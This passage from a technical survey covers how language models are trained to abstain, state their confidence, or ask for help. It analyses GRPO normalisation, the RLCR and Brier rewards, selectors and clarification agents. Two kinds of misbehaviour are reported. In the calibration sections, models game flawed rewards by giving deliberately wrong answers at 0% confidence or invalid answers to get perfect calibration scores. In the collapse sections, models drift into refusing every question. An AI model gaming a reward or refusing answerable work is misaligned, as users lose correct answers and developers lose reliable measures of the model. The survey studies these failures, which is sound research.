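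The collapse can be temporary. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the median probability stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 updates and then returned to 100%. Most developers would have stopped training long before then. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had not recovered after 8,000 updates. The theory predicts such late recoveries, because the model can slowly learn to separate the questions worth answering from the rest.

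These experiments were designed so that answering earned less reward on average than refusing, and they restricted the first word of each response to a choice between the two. The paper did not test models that can refuse in their own words. Still, it is easy in practice to find questions that make answering worse than refusing. On one public test of factual knowledge with λ = 1, only three of more than 36 leading models of 2025 scored above zero.

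### How group normalisation erases the penalty

GRPO adds another problem once answers become rare. Suppose one response in a group of G is an answer with reward r, and the other G − 1 are abstentions with reward 0. The group's mean is r/G, and its variance is

r²/G − r²/G² = r²(G − 1)/G²,

so its standard deviation is |r|·√(G − 1)/G. The advantage of the one answer is therefore

(r − r/G) / (|r|·√(G − 1)/G) = ±√(G − 1),

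with a plus sign if the answer is correct and a minus sign if it is wrong. The size of r has cancelled out. In a group of eight, a single wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65 whether λ is 1, 9 or 100.

If the answer is correct with probability p, its average advantage is

p·√(G − 1) − (1 − p)·√(G − 1) = (2p − 1)·√(G − 1),

which is positive when p is above 1/2. The model therefore trains towards a threshold of 50%, whatever penalty the developer chose. At λ = 9, answering a question with a 70% chance of being right loses 2 points on average. Yet the average advantage of that single answer is 0.4 × 2.65 = +1.06, so training makes answering more likely.

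This holds only while most groups contain at most one answer. When answers are more common, λ again affects the direction of training, which on the 70% question is towards abstaining. The two effects can balance where the model answers such questions at a rate on the order of 1/G. How often the model answers then depends on the number of responses the developer samples instead of the penalty.

Even when the model answers often enough for λ to matter, dividing by the standard deviation limits λ's effect. In one calculation for a question with a 30% chance of a correct answer, raising λ from 1 to 9 doubled the push towards abstaining, but raising it from 9 to 200 added only about 6%.

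The simplest fix is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The advantage of a single wrong answer in a group of eight is then −0.875 at λ = 1 and −7.875 at λ = 9. This restores the penalty but doesn't prevent the collapse, which also occurred in the Qwen2.5 experiments that didn't divide by the standard deviation. Another common technique, discarding groups in which every response earns the same reward and sampling new ones, also doesn't help. Each update is larger but requires more sampled responses, so the reward pushes the model towards abstention just as fast per response.

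TruthRL divides by the standard deviation, but it uses λ = 1, which already gives a threshold of 50%. Its results are therefore not evidence that the same method would work with a larger penalty.

### Testing the explanation on other training runs

The published results of Reinforced Hesitation allow a rough check on the first condition, though neither paper makes this comparison. On the logic puzzles, the λ = 0 model was right 83.7% of the time and wrong about 16%. Always answering would therefore score 0.837 − 0.16λ, which is zero at λ = 5.2. The same calculation gives a break-even penalty of 7.7 for MATH and 1.0 for MedMCQA.

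| Task | λ | Score per question for always answering | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 5 | +0.04 | Selective answering |
| Logic puzzles | 10 | −0.76 | Near-collapse, then recovery |
| Logic puzzles | 20 | −2.36 | Universal abstention |
| MATH | 5 | +0.31 | 13% abstention |
| MATH | 10 | −0.26 | 34% abstention, after an unstable period |
| MedMCQA | 2 | −0.50 | 79% abstention |
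| MedMCQA | 5 | −2.00 | 93% abstention |
| MedMCQA | 10 | −4.49 | More than 99% abstention |

At λ = 10, the model's abstention rate on easy puzzles reached 97% at update 80 and fell back to 10% by update 300. The 7-billion-parameter run recovered in a similar way, but much later. The puzzle runs used neither a KL penalty nor division by the standard deviation, so neither can have caused the collapse at λ = 20. The losses from always answering are enough to explain it.

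The medical runs show that the first condition doesn't guarantee a collapse. At λ = 2 and λ = 5, always answering would have lost points, but the models still learned to answer selectively. At λ = 10, abstaining on everything was a reasonable outcome, because none of the medical models, including the λ = 5 model, reached the 91% accuracy needed to avoid a negative score at that penalty.

In Jha and colleagues' results, too, each model mostly did whichever earned more, answering or abstaining. With +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, Granite would have averaged −0.06 points per question by always answering. It abstained on 78% of questions when abstaining earned 0 and on 100% when abstaining earned +0.3. Qwen would have averaged 0.35 by always answering, slightly more than the highest reward for abstaining, and it kept answering most questions.

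The check is approximate because it uses the accuracy of finished models. Early in training, the puzzle model often ran out of space before finishing a hard puzzle, so it was probably losing points even at penalties below 5.2. A developer can get a better estimate by measuring the starting model's accuracy on the training questions and dividing the share it gets right by the share it gets wrong. A penalty above that ratio carries a risk of collapse. The developer should then track coverage as well as reward during training, since reward rises whether or not the model collapses. The collapse paper instead recommends making the model answer every question in training and report its confidence, and applying the threshold only afterwards.

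## Training a confidence report or a separate selector

A model can be trained to give its best answer to every question, so that it can't drift into refusing them all. Each answer comes with an estimate of the chance that it is right. The estimate can be a number that the model writes after its answer or a score from a selector, a separate model that reads the finished answer. A simple program then applies Chow's rule to the estimate, so the developer can set the error penalty after training instead of building it into the reward.

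### Scoring a stated probability

To train a model to state its confidence, a developer needs a reward that is highest when the stated number equals the true chance of being right. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Some reasonable-looking scores don't have it. Suppose a model states confidence q and loses the distance between q and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the average loss is

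p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p).

At p = 0.7 this is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. The model would learn to state 100% confidence in an answer that is right 70% of the time.

Squaring the distance solves this problem. The squared distance is the Brier score, and its average is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on q, so the loss is lowest at q = p. At p = 0.7, the average loss is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

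However, the second term is zero at p = 0 as well as at p = 1. A model can therefore get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the Brier score alone, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

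### Adding a point for a correct answer

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by also paying for correctness. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])².

A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one loses q². With a stated confidence of 70%, these are 0.91 and −0.49. Subtracting the average Brier score from p gives the average reward:

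p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

If the model accurately states its chance p of being right, its expected reward is p². It therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true chance of being right. Overconfidence lowers the expected reward by the square of the gap between the stated confidence and p. For example, stating 100% for an answer with a 40% chance of being right gives an expected reward of 0.16 − 0.36 = −0.20.

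The Brier score can't be replaced by just any proper scoring rule. Log loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, charges −ln q for a correct answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. With a point added for correctness, the average reward at q = p is

p + p·ln p + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p).

At p = 0.4, the average reward is 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence receives 0, so the model does better by discarding an answer that had a 40% chance of being right. Discarding increases the average reward whenever that chance is below about 65%. Doubling the weight of the Brier score creates the same problem below 50%. The table shows the average rewards when the stated confidence is accurate.

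| Chance of being right | RLCR | With the Brier score doubled | With log loss instead | Brier score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition. At every stated confidence q, the reward for correctness must be at least as large as the scoring rule's penalty for a correct answer minus its penalty for a wrong one. For the Brier score, this difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1. For log loss, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero.

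An experiment confirmed the problem on an artificial task, in which a model sees at most five draws and guesses the next one from five options. The model could also give an invalid answer. The model trained with log loss did so almost every time, and had perfect calibration and zero accuracy. With the Brier score, accuracy was 34.4%. The log-loss model did not collapse on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, where its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

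Tan and colleagues did find deliberate failure on ordinary datasets. These are the accuracies of their Qwen2.5 model on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, and on the easiest part of the mathematics set DeepMath-103K:

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
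| Brier score doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Log loss with a point for correctness | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

As the theory predicts, log loss does more damage than the doubled Brier score, and both do proportionally the most damage on hard questions. The same two rewards did little harm on another mathematics set, BigMath, so a developer who tests a bad reward on only one dataset could miss the problem. Limiting stated confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203 and dividing the log term by ln 202 makes log loss safe, because the penalties for right and wrong answers then never differ by more than 1. A model trained with this smaller log term stayed about as accurate as one trained only for correctness.

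### One number for every threshold

The RLCR reward is closely related to Chow's rule. In the scheme that puts the threshold in the scores, a correct answer scores 1 − t at threshold t, a wrong one scores −t, and an abstention scores 0. If the same response is scored at every threshold from 0 to 1, counting as an answer where t is below the stated confidence q and as an abstention elsewhere, its average score is q − q²/2 when correct and −q²/2 when wrong. Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − q)² and −q², which is exactly the RLCR reward.

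RLCR therefore trains a model for every threshold at once, with equal weight on each. Tan and colleagues prove that unequal weights, like equal ones, never let a model earn more reward by deliberately answering wrongly. A developer who expects a high error penalty could use unequal weights to make confidence estimates near the top of the scale count for more.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For a third of the questions, they removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, and for another third they removed both, so the model had good reason to be unsure. After answering, the model wrote a short analysis of what might be wrong with its answer, then gave a confidence between 0 and 1.

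Calibration error is computed by sorting answers into ten bins by stated confidence. It is the average gap between a bin's mean confidence and its accuracy, with larger bins counting for more. The ranking score is the probability that a correct answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level. The table gives results on complete HotpotQA questions and the average over six datasets not used in training.

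| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

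The model trained only for correctness was right 63% of the time, but its stated confidence was always close to 100%, so its calibration error was 0.37. RLCR reduced the error to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model, to predict whether the first model was right, and it achieved most of the same improvement. RLCR's advantage over the classifier was clearer on the other datasets, especially in ranking.

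An average calibration error of 0.21 is still large, and the size and direction of the error varied between datasets. On TriviaQA, the error was only 0.06. On CommonsenseQA, the RLCR model was right 91% of the time with a calibration error of 0.30, so its confidence was mostly far too low. On SimpleQA, it was right 12% of the time with an error of 0.34, so its confidence was mostly far too high. The same threshold would withhold many correct answers on CommonsenseQA and release many wrong ones on SimpleQA.

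RLCR's advantage also depended on the task and the model. In a separate experiment on mathematics, RLCR and the classifier both had a calibration error of 0.10, but the classifier ranked answers better (0.78 versus 0.67). With Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23.

Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a ternary reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for an error. Its calibration error was 0.31 when they told it never to abstain and asked it to state its confidence, which it had not learned to do. The result therefore doesn't show which method is better at choosing when to answer.

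### Preventing universal abstention

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* explains why training a confidence report avoids the collapse into abstention. The training signal fades when a model learns to abstain and rarely answers, but a model that must always answer has every response graded. The gradient on the stated confidence q is 2(p − q), where p is the probability that the answer is correct, so it is strongest when q is furthest from p.

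The paper recommends giving correctness more weight than RLCR does. When the model's confidence is accurate, its average reward under RLCR is p², where p is the chance of a correct answer. Raising p from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01 to that average, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.19, so the model gets little reward for improving on its hardest questions. Doubling the reward for correctness makes the average p² + p, and the same improvements then add 0.11 and 0.29.

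The experiments used this doubled reward on the mixture of easy and hard factual questions that had made Qwen2.5-1.5B stop answering. In three runs, coverage at the 82% threshold rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model, final coverage was 98%, accuracy 94% and the Brier score 0.05.

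These experiments used a small linear function to read confidence from the model's internal state, so they don't test confidence that the model writes as text. Models trained with RLCR write their confidence and kept answering, but Damani and colleagues didn't design the training questions to provoke a collapse. The linear function also caused the smaller model's low coverage at the start. The model could answer more than 90% of the questions in that group, but the function gave fewer than half of them a confidence above the threshold.

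### A selector for finished answers

A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train only the selector. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compared this approach with reinforcement learning, using Qwen3-14B and short factual questions from TriviaQA.

The simplest filter asks the original model whether its proposed answer is true or false. If z is the raw score of the word "True" minus that of "False", the estimated probability of a correct answer is

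1/(1 + e^−(αz + β)).

The researchers fitted α and β on 500 labelled questions so that the estimates matched how often the model was right. This changes the probabilities but not the ranking. To build the learned selector, they collected four answers to each of 2,000 questions and fine-tuned a copy of the model to predict which of the 8,000 answers were correct. They updated only a small set of added parameters, then calibrated the selector on the same 500 questions.

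The four reinforcement learning variants used the scheme whose scores include the threshold. All were trained with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, and generated eight responses each time a question came up. The first variant compared the responses in two groups of four and the second compared all eight together, with each question keeping the same threshold throughout in both. The third presented each question with all three thresholds, and the fourth did the same but always used 75% in the reward.

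The tests used thresholds of 65% and 85%, which were new to the trained models. There were 2,000 test questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Each score below is the average number of points per 100 questions, and scores for the trained methods are averaged over three runs.

| Method | TriviaQA: score | Coverage | Selective risk | NQ-Open: score | Coverage | Selective risk |
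|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in the prompt | −14.12 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −27.86 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, groups of four | −0.94 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −3.81 | 12.8% | 55.6% |
| Groups of eight | −0.12 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −3.56 | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| Groups of eight, three thresholds per question | +0.91 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −2.25 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| The same with a fixed reward | −2.67 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −7.69 | 23.4% | 58.5% |
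| Calibrated true-or-false filter | +2.42 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −3.08 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | **+4.25** | 30.9% | 14.5% | −1.20 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | none | **0** | 0% | none |

On TriviaQA, the calibrated filter released about 15.6 correct answers and 4.6 wrong ones per 100 questions, while the selector released about 26.4 correct and 4.5 wrong. Nearly all the extra coverage came at the 85% threshold, where the filter released 0.1% of its answers (2 of 2,000) and the selector released 20.9%. At the 65% threshold, both answered about 40% of the questions, but selective risk was 23.0% for the filter and 16.2% for the selector.

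The selector beat the filter by 1.6 to 2.0 points in all three runs because it ranked answers better. The chance that a correct answer scored above a wrong one rose from 0.78 to 0.85. Fitting α and β on the selector's 8,000 labelled answers before the usual calibration gave almost exactly the same result as the ordinary filter, so the extra labels didn't help without a better score.

Reinforcement learning clearly taught the model to abstain more, but the comparisons between variants were inconclusive. Using the stated threshold in the reward gained 3.6 points on average over the fixed reward. The three runs gave differences of +5.1, +7.5 and −1.9, and the 99% interval ran from −2.2 to +8.4. The intervals for the effects of group size and the number of thresholds per question also included zero.

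The effect may be weak partly because the threshold often cancels out of the training signal. At a threshold of 65%, a correct answer earns 0.35 and a wrong one −0.65. At 85%, they earn 0.15 and −0.85. The difference is 1 in both cases, and training compares each response with the average of the others in its group, so the threshold has no effect when every response in the group is an answer. The model can learn to be more careful at a higher threshold only from groups that mix answers and abstentions.

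On NQ-Open, the selector was again the best of the methods that gave any answers, but abstaining on every question would have scored higher. At the 85% threshold, 34% of the answers it released were wrong, more than twice the 15% at which answering breaks even. The selector ranked answers to the new questions better than the original model did, with a ranking score of 0.79 compared with 0.65, but its probabilities were too high.

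Some of those errors were grading mistakes, because the automatic grader accepted only answers that matched a listed wording. One person, with help from ChatGPT, reviewed 150 responses and judged that 40 of those marked wrong were correct. With these corrections, the selector's score on NQ-Open rose to −0.40, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +0.6, so it may have been roughly as good as always abstaining. Its advantage over the filter on TriviaQA hardly changed.

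### Where trained abstention did better

Mohamadi and colleagues reached a different conclusion on competition mathematics. They trained a Qwen3.5-4B model with an RLCR-style reward and applied Chow's threshold to its stated confidence. They compared this model with their Reinforced Hesitation models, each trained to abstain under one penalty for wrong answers. The table gives the shares of questions the models answered correctly and incorrectly, and they abstained on the rest.

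| λ | Threshold | Correct: RLCR with a threshold | Correct: trained to abstain | Wrong: RLCR with a threshold | Wrong: trained to abstain | Advantage of trained abstention, points per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.7% | 88.5% | 11.3% | 11.4% | −0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 87.3% | 87.6% | 7.4% | 6.3% | +1.5 |
| 2 | 67% | 80.9% | 85.8% | 5.8% | 6.1% | +4.4 |
| 5 | 83% | 80.9% | 81.8% | 5.8% | 5.2% | +4.0 |
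| 10 | 91% | 42.7% | 62.9% | 2.6% | 2.8% | +18.6 |

In principle, the two methods should perform equally well if both models give the same answers and the stated confidence is accurate, because each should then answer exactly when its chance of being right is above the threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues attribute the difference to how a limited model uses its training. Stating an accurate probability for every problem is harder than making one decision at a known penalty.

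The table supports part of this explanation. The RLCR results for λ = 2 and λ = 5 are almost identical, so the model hardly ever stated a confidence between 67% and 83%. It stated a confidence between 83% and 91% for about 41% of its answers. A small change in the threshold could therefore leave coverage unchanged or halve it.

The stated confidence was also too low. The answers the model withheld when the threshold rose from 50% to 67% were right 80% of the time (6.4 of 8.0 points). At λ = 2, keeping the 50% threshold would have reduced the advantage of trained abstention from 4.4 points to about 1.2. At λ = 10, using the 83% threshold would have reduced it from 18.6 to about 12. These thresholds come from the test results, so the figures are optimistic, but they suggest that calibrating the confidence on separate problems would have helped.

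Calibration would not have closed the whole gap at λ = 10. Raising the threshold from 83% to 91% cut RLCR's coverage from 87% to 45% but lowered its selective risk only from 6.7% to 5.7%. The model trained to abstain had a selective risk of 4.2% at 66% coverage. Changing the threshold cannot fix RLCR's poor ranking of its answers, since the most confident ones were hardly more reliable than the rest.

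The choice of reward can also raise or lower stated confidence. The Brier score penalises overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size equally. Tan and colleagues designed proper rewards that penalise one more than the other, and the trained models' confidence was mostly biased in the expected direction. The reward that most strongly favours underconfidence gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. A mistake at 99% confidence therefore loses 3.6 points, compared with about 1 under the Brier score. But the model trained with this reward was only 33% accurate on DeepMath's easy problems, compared with 51% for RLCR.

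### Why the results differ

The three comparisons of trained abstention with a threshold on confidence used very different conditions:

| | Mohamadi and colleagues | *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* | *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Competition mathematics | Short factual questions | Short factual questions |
| Model | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B | Qwen3-14B |
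| Runs | One per penalty | Three with the small model, one with the large | Three per trained method |
| Source of confidence | Number written by the model | Linear function of the internal state | Separately trained selector |
| Better method | Trained abstention | Confidence report | Selector |

The mathematics model was so accurate that answering every question would have earned a positive score at most of the penalties tested, so it had little pressure to abstain on every question. This is compatible with the collapse experiments, which deliberately used questions on which always answering lost points.

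The amount of training also differed. Each mathematics model learned from up to about 307,000 responses (150 updates with 256 problems and eight responses to each). Each reinforcement learning run with Qwen3-14B used 12,096 responses to 504 questions, about one twenty-fifth as many. The selector had the advantage of learning from 2,000 questions. The twelve reinforcement learning runs took 23.7 hours in total, while the three selector runs took 1.9 hours, plus under two hours to generate the candidate answers. The study shows that a selector gives better results when training is limited, but not whether reinforcement learning would catch up with much more training.

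The way model versions were chosen for testing also slightly favoured trained abstention. Mohamadi and colleagues saved each model at several points in training and picked the version that scored best on the same 2,538 problems they used for the comparison. They could pick a version of each model trained to abstain for its own penalty, but had to use one RLCR model for all five penalties. This is unlikely to explain a gap of 18.6 points, but it could account for some of the 1.5-point gap at λ = 1.

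### Choosing a method

A confidence score is the better choice if the error penalty will vary, because raising the cut-off on a fixed set of scores can only remove answers. A threshold written in the prompt has no such guarantee. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a stated threshold of 75%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the option to abstain and not to the threshold.

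Training one model on several stated thresholds has not solved this. In the same paper, a model trained on two thresholds did not respond consistently to new ones, and it stopped abstaining when one line was added to the prompt. The single Reinforced Hesitation model trained on all penalties was also far less responsive than the models trained separately for each penalty. But if the penalty is fixed and high, training a model for that penalty has produced the best result so far, at least on mathematics.

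The methods also differ in how much computation they need to run. A model trained to abstain needs no extra step after its response, though covering several penalties may require storing several models. A selector has to read each finished answer, so the system also generates the answers it withholds, which at 31% coverage are more than two-thirds of the total. This wasted computation matters little for short factual answers but much more for long chains of reasoning. RLCR needs no second model but writes more text. On HotpotQA it used 249 tokens per question, compared with 92 for the model trained only for correctness. Leaving out the written analysis reduced this to 113 tokens but raised calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09.

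None of these methods is reliable on new kinds of question without further checks. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* found that a calibrated true-or-false score beat the "I abstain" instruction at a 50% threshold when the calibration used labels from the test questions. When calibrated on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA, another set of factual questions, the score did worse than the instruction at a 75% threshold. A developer can recalibrate a score with a few hundred labelled questions from the new source, which is much easier than retraining a model to abstain.

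Recalibration mostly prevents bad answers, but it may leave few good ones to release. On NQ-Open, the selector released only 4.3% of the answers at its strictest primary cut-off, and 66% of those were correct by automatic grading, barely enough to break even at a 65% threshold. A recalibrated selector would probably have withheld almost everything, which is right for that model but of little use to someone who needs an answer.

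## Stopping to ask part-way through a longer task

A model that works through a long proof or books a trip can stop at any of the many decisions it makes along the way. Stopping early saves the remaining work, but a model that continues for longer can use what it has learned so far. The model has to stop before it takes an irreversible step, such as paying for a non-refundable ticket.

### The value of continuing

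Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, add a "stop" action that a language model can choose before any token of its reasoning. A correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and stopping earns a fixed reward r. The value of continuing is the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the question and the reasoning so far. The model stops when this probability falls below r, so r is the confidence threshold.

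Suppose a task has three steps, the model gets each one right 90% of the time, and any wrong step spoils the result. It completes 0.9³ = 72.9% of tasks correctly. If handing a task to a person is worth 0.6 points, after allowing for the person's mistakes and time, the model should start the task itself. A quick test after step one then gives it new information. Out of 1,000 tasks, step one goes wrong in 100, and the work fails the test in 90 of those and in 60 of the other 900.

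| Test after step one | Tasks | Step one right | Value of continuing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 850 | 840 | 0.80 | Continue |
| Failed | 150 | 60 | 0.32 | Hand over |

Continuing every time earns 729 points, handing over everything at the start earns 600, and handing over only after a failed test earns 770. Handing over can be better even if step one is certainly right. The model would finish 81% of such tasks correctly, while an expert who gets each remaining step right 95% of the time would finish 90%. Calling the expert is therefore worthwhile if the call deducts less than about 0.09 points.

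The rule can also make the model stop too early. At r = 0.75, the starting value of 0.729 is below the threshold, so the model hands over all 1,000 tasks and earns 750 points. It would earn 793 by starting every task and handing over only the 150 with failed tests. The rule stops too early here because its estimate of 0.729 leaves out the option to stop later.

Davidov and colleagues prove that, with exact values, their rule does at least as well on average as always finishing, or as applying the same threshold once before the first token. A rule that waits for a fixed later point can do better if unpromising reasoning sometimes recovers. They prove that their rule is optimal only for a model whose answers are already as good as they can be, and such a model would seldom need to abstain.

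### Estimating the value from unfinished reasoning

To estimate the value, Davidov and colleagues let the model finish many solutions, and then they label each one right or wrong. They give every partial version of a solution the same label as the finished one. They then train a probe, a very small network that reads the model's internal state at each token, to predict that label. Labelling the intermediate answers instead would be misleading, because the model may later correct a wrong answer or change a right one to a wrong one.

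They tested this on two small models. The table shows selective risk on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems. Each of the middle columns shows the best competing method.

| Model | Answering everything | 10% coverage, deciding before the first token | 10% coverage, deciding after 100 tokens | 10% coverage, deciding at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 84% | 66% | 67% | 36% |
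| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57% | 31% | 25% | 9% |

Such low coverage loses most of the correct answers. Qwen gets 43 of every 100 problems right when it answers them all, but only about 9 at 10% coverage. On GSM8K, the easier school mathematics set, abstaining on 10% of problems raised accuracy on those answered from 87–88% to 92%. This loses roughly one correct answer for each error avoided, while abstaining at random would lose about seven.

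Deciding whether to abstain before the first token saves the most computation. The probe kept 63% to 86% of that saving at 10% abstention, and 92% to 95% at 90% abstention. A probe trained on GSM8K also worked almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench itself, although both datasets consist of mathematics problems.

Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed reward r is a limitation. A problem the model has nearly solved may be worth finishing even at moderate confidence, because little work remains. In tasks with real consequences, r also changes after an irreversible step, because a person who takes over then has to deal with the damage.

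### Asking for the missing fact

A model that lacks a fact can ask the user for it instead of answering or abstaining. Unlike deferring, asking leaves the model in charge of the task. Suppose an agent must book one of two flights and estimates a 60% chance that the user needs the earlier one. If the penalty for a wrong booking is 1 point, booking the earlier flight now has an expected penalty of 0.4, so a question that would settle the matter is worth asking if its penalty is less than 0.4. If the user can easily change the booking, the penalty for a mistake might be only 0.1. The expected penalty for booking now is then 0.04, and a question with a penalty of 0.05 is not worth asking.

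In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) have a language model make this comparison without extra training. The model lists what the user might want, weights each possibility, simulates the user's replies and estimates how much each reply would improve its action. It asks only if the expected improvement is greater than the penalty for asking. On household tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44%, though it asked about five times as often. Ordinary reasoning models asked less as their reasoning effort increased, which is similar to Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reasoning training reduced abstention.

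### Rewarding a useful "I don't know"

A model can also abstain and name what is missing, so that the user can supply it. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to do this. In one example, the model must find x² + y from an equation for x, with no definition of y. It earns 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for pointing out that y is undefined, but 0 if it attempts an answer. On answerable questions, it earns 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". Correct formatting earns a separate point.

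This reward teaches a model to recognise unanswerable questions, but not to abstain when an answerable question is too hard for it. When a question is answerable, even a hopeless guess scores better than abstaining. Suppose the model solves 60% of answerable questions and correctly explains what is missing in 80% of unanswerable ones. If a question is unanswerable with probability u, answering earns 0.6(1 − u) on average and abstaining earns 0.86u − (1 − u), so abstaining is better only when u is above 65%.

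During training, a second 3-billion-parameter model checks each explanation against a reference written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3. Liang and colleagues chose a strict checker so that the model could not easily earn points with vague explanations. For the final tests they used a stronger one, OpenAI's o4-mini. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on 4,600 worked examples. These are the results on about 2,900 test questions:

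| Version | Answerable: correct | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Before training, five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| No reward for the explanation | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
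| No penalty for refusing answerable questions | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

The reward for explanations raised the share of correct ones by only about 5 points. Putting five examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, produced most of the improvement without any training. Liang and colleagues describe performance on answerable questions as preserved, which is true compared with the original model. But the version trained without unanswerable questions scored 10 points higher on answerable questions. On these, Abstain-R1 loses about 1.1 correct answers for each error it avoids, but it stops inventing answers to most of the unanswerable ones.

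### Agents that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, an early system that decided when to ask. For example, someone might tell a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model lists possible next actions and gives each a confidence score, and a cut-off set by conformal prediction removes the unlikely ones. If more than one action remains, the robot asks a person to choose.

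If errors at different steps were independent, a 90% success guarantee at each of three steps would guarantee only about 73% for the whole task. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks, scoring each past task by the lowest confidence the model gave to the correct action at any step. With a target of 75%, a robot arm sorting toy food succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. The guarantee assumes that the person helping always chooses correctly.

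More recent tests let the agent discover the gaps as it works. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each altered to have three to five missing, ambiguous or contradictory facts. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who replied only to questions about one of those facts. The table shows the share of tasks that agents passed in at least one of three attempts, and how well they asked questions.

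| Task and model | Passed, given all facts | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Programming, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
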